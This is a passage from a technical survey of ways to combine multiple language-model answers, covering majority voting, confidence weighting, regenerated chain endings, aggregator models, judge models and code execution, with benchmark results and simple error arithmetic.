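On this benchmark, voting raised accuracy three times as much for models that answered without reasoning, but only because they had about three times as many errors to remove. On the other four benchmarks, voting removed 16.3% of errors for models that reasoned and 9.1% for those that did not.

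Althoubi found that reasoning makes errors more repetitive. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, two wrong answers to the same problem matched 30% of the time with reasoning off and 49% with it on. The share rose in all ten comparisons between the two modes. Althoubi could repeat nine of these using only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice, and the share rose in all nine. This repetition should make voting less effective, but reasoning also cut the share of problems on which the model was usually wrong from 36.9% to 13.6%, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

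*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) studies repeated errors in a mathematics competition for AI systems, using the same arithmetic as for averaging correlated forecasts. If the errors of two attempts have an average correlation of 0.3, eight attempts are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of attempts is worth more than 3.3. This is only a rough guide to votes, which count answers instead of averaging them. Giving each attempt a different strategy, such as trying small cases first or working backwards, didn't work as a remedy. Changes to the prompt moved the score by about two points at most, while replacing OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with the larger gpt-oss-120b raised it by eight. More attempts could lower the score, because they shared a fixed amount of computing time. With 32 attempts instead of eight, the smaller model's score fell from 31 to 26.

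Current models do a great deal of reasoning unprompted, which makes its effect harder to separate from the other causes. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that the model averages 44 minutes and $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index of benchmarks. Adding "think step by step" to such a task changes very little about what the model does. A vote over five samples would cost about $133 per task, and the 40 samples that Wang and colleagues used in 2022 would cost more than $1,000.

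If a vote corrects *f* answers and spoils *b*, the net change could easily be noise unless it is at least about twice the square root of *f* + *b*. GPT-5's 18 corrections on the older LSAT questions are well above the threshold of about 8.5. In Mehta's experiment, the vote changed 32 of Claude's answers, so the net loss of four is below the threshold of about 11.

Voting can now add little on some very hard benchmarks because scores are already close to 100%. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scores 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-3, so voting could add at most two points to the first score and a tenth of a point to the second. It has much more room to improve on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, where it scores 72.6%. But those tasks end in a changed file or a completed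 form, and counting identical answers is not an obvious way to combine several attempts.

Other uses of extra computation can still help the newer models. BrowseComp tests how well a model finds obscure information online. jc-aiwiki, a website that summarizes Anthropic's June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, lists BrowseComp scores of 88.0% with one agent and 93.3% with several, which would mean 44% fewer errors. But several agents can divide up a search, so this is not evidence about voting.

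### The 2023 inference in light of these results

In 2023, Qiu and colleagues suspected that then-current training and inference methods struggle with consistency about time, partly because step-by-step prompts barely changed GPT-4's results. GPT-4 had room to improve, since it contradicted itself on 27% of the pairs when it answered directly. It probably wasn't already reasoning step by step in those direct answers, because the solved examples in the prompt called for a plain "yes" or "no". With only 224 pairs, noise could still explain the result, but it was reasonable to doubt that step-by-step prompts helped.

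Doubts about how much prompts help the strongest models have held up fairly well. Gu and Chen's step-by-step prompt had almost no effect on GPT-5.4-mini, even though the model's answers contained many contradictions that it could have removed. Majority voting also removed few of GPT-4o's contradictions in Kim and Hwang's tests. Counterfactual-consistency prompting is an exception, apparently because it makes the model consider the opposite question, which an ordinary request for step-by-step reasoning does not.

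Qiu and colleagues' conclusion is now too pessimistic as a claim about training and inference in general. The same GPT-5.4-mini became much more consistent when it reasoned for longer, and o4-mini, an older reasoning model, got 96.9% of the families entirely right. Qiu and colleagues also suggested that models might need perception and action, in a real or simulated environment, before their grasp of time could improve enough. GPT-5.4-mini improved without these, although in logic rather than chronology. Longer reasoning can still make a model less consistent on a particular kind of question, as it did on the quantifier questions.

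The LSAT, GSM8K and MATH-500 results are weak evidence for or against the inference. When voting adds nothing to a score of 97.4%, there are few errors it can correct, but voting doesn't compare answers to related questions. Very high accuracy limits how often a model can contradict itself, but only on questions as easy for it as those in the benchmark. GPT-5.4-mini got almost all of Gu and Chen's original questions right, and most of its contradictions appeared when they added a negation or reversed a rule.

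## Choosing among answers by something other than agreement

When most of a model's chains share an error, correcting it requires information that a majority vote does not use, such as the model's token probabilities, the text of the chains or the output of a program.

### Coverage and selection

Suppose a model answers a question ten times. Three answers are right, five give the same wrong answer, and the other two are wrong in different ways. A majority vote selects the repeated wrong answer, although a perfect judge could have picked one of the three right ones.

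Coverage is the chance that at least one of *N* samples is right. If each sample is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) puts it,

$$C_N = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

Selection accuracy is the chance that the chosen answer is right. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) calls the difference between coverage and selection accuracy the generation-verification gap. If further samples in the example keep the same proportions, going from 10 samples to 40 raises coverage from 97% to almost 100% but lowers the chance that the vote is right from about 24% to about 7%.

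Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested three open reasoning models on 150 competition mathematics problems. A majority vote over 16 chains was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, at least one chain had the right answer in only 43% of cases, so even a perfect selector would have corrected fewer than half of the errors.

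High coverage means little when a question has few possible answers. Someone who guesses at random 16 times on a four-option question has a 99% chance of being right at least once. On yes-or-no questions like the before-and-after pairs, ten random guesses give a 99.9% chance.

### Stopping early

Some methods only reduce the number of samples, without adding information to the vote. Adaptive-Consistency, from 2023, stops sampling once the leading answer is likely to stay ahead of the second. If every split between two answers is equally likely before sampling, four identical answers in a row make it 97% probable that this answer is the more common one, so a rule with a 95% threshold would stop there. After a three-to-one split, the probability is only 81%, and sampling would continue.

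*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues, 2026) compared this rule with ordinary voting. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b needed 29% as many tokens with the rule as with voting to close 99% of the gap between its single-sample accuracy and the best accuracy voting achieved. In two of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the rule never closed that much of the gap.

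Waiting for each batch of samples before deciding on the next also takes time. To avoid this delay, Sultan and Astudillo start all the chains at once and drop some along the way (*Confidence-Weighted Token Set Cover for Early Hypothesis Pruning in Self-Consistency*, 2025). They keep a group of confident chains that together contain every distinct token written so far. In many cases this was as accurate as voting and used 10 to 35% fewer tokens. They identified the savings by comparing several pruning schedules against the answer key, so a user who must choose a schedule in advance might save less.

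Neither method corrects a systematic error. Early stopping just returns it sooner.

### Weighting votes by confidence

A model's token probabilities could show which chains to trust. The simple measures that Bahuguna tried did not separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, look at shorter stretches of a chain, because an average over the whole chain can hide a brief moment of doubt. They define confidence at token *i* as

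$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \log P_i(j)$$

where the sum covers the *k* most probable tokens. The value is high when one token has nearly all the probability, because the logarithms of the others are then large negative numbers. With *k* = 2, an even split gives 0.69 and a split of 99% to 1% gives 2.31.

In one version, the researchers averaged this over the last 2,048 tokens of each chain, kept the most confident 10% of chains and let those vote, with more weight for the more confident ones. These are some of the results with 512 chains per problem:

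| Model and benchmark | One chain | Plain vote | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA Diamond | 62.8% | 72.5% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

AIME and HMMT, another mathematics competition, have 30 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. The largest gain is about four problems, and the gain to 99.9% and the loss in the last row are about one problem each. Fu and colleagues averaged over 64 draws from a large pool of chains, which removes most of the sampling noise but doesn't show how well the method would work on other problems.

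A second version saves tokens by cutting off a chain as soon as its confidence drops below a threshold, which is set from 16 complete chains. It stops sampling when one answer has 95% of the weighted vote. On AIME 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored 97.9% this way, compared with 97.1% for a plain vote, and used 84.7% fewer tokens.

The method fails when a model is confident and wrong, which Fu and colleagues name as a key limitation. In the example with ten samples, discarding the less confident chains could remove all three right answers. Iwase and colleagues found that confidence tended to favor wrong chains in Ministral 3 14B. When they compared a right chain with a wrong one for the same problem, the right chain had the higher confidence at the end only 35 to 42% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

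### Regenerating the end of a chain

Iwase and colleagues' own method, prefix consistency, weights votes without using probabilities. It cuts each chain off after three quarters of its length and has the model write a new ending. If the new ending leads to the same answer, that answer gets a full vote. Otherwise, the old and new answers each get a much smaller vote (an eighth, in the version that did best on the hardest problems).

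This helps because a new ending tends to reproduce right answers more often than wrong ones. With gpt-oss-120b on problems from HMMT's February 2026 competition, it reproduced a right answer 87.8% of the time and a wrong one 48.1% of the time. Right answers were more stable in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

Call these two rates *r* with the subscripts *C* (correct) and *W* (wrong). If a question has only two possible answers and the right one has probability *p*, a share *p* × *r* of the chains gives the right answer twice, and a share (1 − *p*) × *r* gives the wrong answer twice. Chains that change their answer add equally to both sides. With enough chains, the right answer therefore wins whenever

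$$p > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W}$$

With the rates above, the threshold is about 35%, while an ordinary vote needs more than 50%. In the example with ten samples, about 2.6 of the three right chains would repeat their answer, compared with 2.4 of the five that share an error. The right answer would be slightly ahead, but with so few chains the outcome would depend mostly on luck.

When each method was allowed a million tokens per problem, prefix consistency matched or beat plain voting and the confidence methods on the two harder benchmarks. It also came close to plain voting's best accuracy with typically a fifth to a fourth as many tokens. It saved few or no tokens where single chains were already almost as accurate as the vote.

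However, regenerating the end of the chain will reproduce a stable error. If the shared error in the example recurred 65% of the time, it would beat the right answer by 3.3 to 2.6. A misreading in the first few lines is especially likely to recur, because the model writes the new ending from text that already contains it.

### Models that read the candidates

A model can also read the competing solutions and choose among them. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) describes a question about whether Alice is related to Bob under a tax rule that covers a taxpayer's nieces and nephews. Eight of 12 chains wrongly treated Alice as the taxpayer and answered "false". The other four correctly identified her as the daughter of Bob's brother and answered "true". A majority vote would select the wrong answer, but a model that compares the chains can find the step where they diverge and check it against the question.

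Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Majority is not always right*, trained a small model, AggLM, to do this. It reads eight solutions to a problem and writes a final one, which may combine parts of several. In training it received a reward when the final answer was right. The researchers included every set of solutions in which the majority was wrong, plus some in which it was right, since training only on the first kind worked less well. These are the results for solutions from Qwen3-1.7B, the model from which they built AggLM:

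| Benchmark | One chain | Vote of 8 | AggLM | At least one of 8 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 50.9% | 67.9% | 70.7% | 76.5% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.7% | 45.9% | 50.0% | 61.4% |
| HMMT 2024 | 22.5% | 29.0% | 33.3% | 36.7% |
| HMMT 2025 | 22.8% | 26.7% | 32.1% | 44.3% |

AggLM generated about 3,000 to 3,800 tokens per problem, around a third as many as a single solution. Generating eight solutions and a final answer therefore took fewer tokens than generating nine solutions for a vote, not counting the tokens AggLM had to read. On three of the four benchmarks, it also beat a vote over 16 solutions. Training Qwen3-1.7B on the same problems without the aggregation task helped far less, so the gain didn't come only from extra training. But AggLM closed only 27 to 57% of the gap between the vote and coverage.

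Scoring each solution separately worked worse. A 72-billion-parameter reward model gave each solution a score for quality. Picking the solution with the highest score lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 to 56.6%, and using the scores as voting weights gave 62.3%. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) had argued that, as the number of samples grows, weighted voting approaches a higher accuracy than plain voting if the reward model is better than random. The reward model may not have been better than random on these long-reasoning solutions, and a vote with eight samples can also be far from its limit. On solutions that Qwen3-1.7B wrote with its reasoning mode off, using the same reward model's scores mostly worked better than the vote.

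Studies differ widely on how often a selector finds a right answer that the vote rejected. The synthesis step in *PoTRE* (2026), which compares solutions from four agents, recovered 22 to 41% of such answers, depending on the setup. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports 65% on GSM8K and 82% on AMC problems. The AMC figure matches 9 out of 11, so it may come from very few questions.

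A selector with a high recovery rate can still lower accuracy, because it can also overturn correct majorities. The same auditing method kept 91.7% of the correct majorities on AMC, so it lost about one in twelve. It would break even only if there were at least one recoverable minority answer for every ten correct majorities.

*Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) shows this trade-off on 472 GSM8K questions whose 32 samples included both right and wrong answers. Where most samples were right, the trained selector chose correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 99.7% for the vote. The overall scores imply that the selector was right on about 54 of the other 141 questions, compared with about 27 for the vote, so its net gain was only about one percentage point. On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle whose solutions are easy to check,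 the same approach cut errors from 24.7% to 3.1%.

### Whether the judge has to be stronger

In *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger*, Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave the same candidate solutions to different judges. Models with 4 to 12 billion parameters answered each question four times. If the answers differed, a judge read one solution for each distinct answer, without seeing the vote counts. JEEBench, the hardest of the three benchmarks, comes from an Indian engineering entrance exam.

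| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of four | 88.5% | 56.4% | 24.0% |
| Same model as judge, with checklist | 85.1% | 54.1% | 21.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b as judge, with checklist | 93.5% | 62.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b as judge, free-form | 94.1% | 66.0% | 36.7% |
| At least one of four right | 94.5% | 68.8% | 41.8% |

The checklist made the judge quote the facts behind each solution and test its assumptions. It was meant to be the main improvement, but the stronger judge did better without it.

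Agrawal and colleagues use a calculation to explain why self-checking failed. In their GSM8K development questions, an answer with three of four votes was right 77.8% of the time, and an answer with one vote was right 9.7% of the time. To justify overturning a three-to-one vote, a judge would have to be about 32 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. When the models judged their own solutions, they were only 1.6 times as likely to approve a right one as a wrong one, while gpt-oss-120b's ratio was 47.5.

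Half of the questions were altered versions that gpt-oss-120b had already solved while helping to build the test. On the unaltered half, its free-form judgments still beat the vote by 4.5, 9.8 and 13.2 points. The experiment didn't include a vote of eight, which would be a fairer comparison using similar compute. It also didn't test gpt-oss-120b answering the original questions by itself.

Ma and Zhang's results suggest that the second omission could matter a great deal. They replaced the majority answer of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model whenever at least five of Qwen3-30B's eight answers agreed on a different one. Accuracy rose from 69.6% to 83.6%. But a plain vote over Qwen3-30B's eight answers scored 84.0%, so the weaker model's 16 chains added no measurable accuracy.

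Asking a judge several times doesn't remove its systematic errors either. As *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out, a judge that accepts a wrong answer once is likely to accept it again, and other judges are likely to accept it too. A vote among judges can therefore reinforce a shared error, just as a vote among chains can.

### Running code and checking proofs

A program's output depends on what the code does when it runs, so it can contradict what the model expected. Ma and Zhang tested whether this is more useful than further reasoning. After a vote over 16 chains, each model either wrote eight more chains or eight programs that computed the answer. The new result replaced the vote only if enough of the eight agreed on a different answer:

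| Agreement required | Gain from eight more chains | Gain from eight programs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 0.74 points | 2.15 points |
| 6 of 8 | 0.15 points | 2.59 points |
| 7 of 8 | none | 2.52 points |
| 8 of 8 | none | 1.70 points |

Extra chains mostly confirmed the vote or failed to agree. When five programs had to agree, they replaced some right answers with wrong ones, but this never happened at the stricter settings. Both methods used the same number of extra attempts, though a program and a chain may not use the same number of tokens. In an earlier test with gpt-oss-20b, running the programs raised accuracy by 3.3 points, whereas having the model predict what the same programs would print changed no answers. This suggests that running the code matters, although the gain came from only five different questions.

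Most wrong votes went uncorrected. With six programs required to agree, 40% of the wrong votes remained because too few programs gave a usable result, and another 36% because the programs disagreed. In 6.5% of cases, at least six programs produced the same wrong answer as the vote. A program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem, since the model that misread the question also wrote the code.

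External checks can help much more when the task comes with its own test. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of a set of real software issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The second figure is coverage, the share of issues that at least one attempt solved, so reaching it in practice requires a reliable way to recognize a working fix. Without automatic checks, the gains from voting and reward models levelled off after a few hundred samples.

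Bay and Yearick note that such checks are rare and that a wrong answer can pass a finite set of tests. These false passes matter most on hard problems. Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are right, and a test passes every right attempt and 5% of the wrong ones. Only about 17% of the attempts that pass are right, and drawing more samples doesn't change that percentage. A proof checker is much stricter because it verifies every step of a formal proof, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question.

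A program could guarantee consistent answers to a pair of before-and-after questions by comparing the same two extracted dates for both, but a misread date could still make both answers wrong.

### What users of commercial systems can apply

Several of these methods need access that users of commercial systems often don't have. Iwase and colleagues point out that many of these systems hide the chain of thought or show only a summary, so an outside user can't cut a chain short and have the model continue from there. Ahmadpour, Meighani and colleagues (2025) couldn't get internal confidence scores from the closed models they tested in *Limits and Gains of Test-Time Scaling in Vision-Language Reasoning*. Users can still take a vote among answers, use a separate judge or run external checks, because these need only the visible answers.

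Ahmadpour and colleagues compared choosing answers by vote with choosing them by a judge's scores, using mathematical questions about images. The judge did better for two closed models, by 4.3 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 1.4 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, while voting did better for three open models, by 4.3 to 7.1 points. The percentages are consistent with a sample of 211 questions, in which case Gemini's difference would be three questions.

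When a commercial system makes several attempts in parallel, its published score doesn't show how it combined them. The BrowseComp result for several Claude agents is one example.
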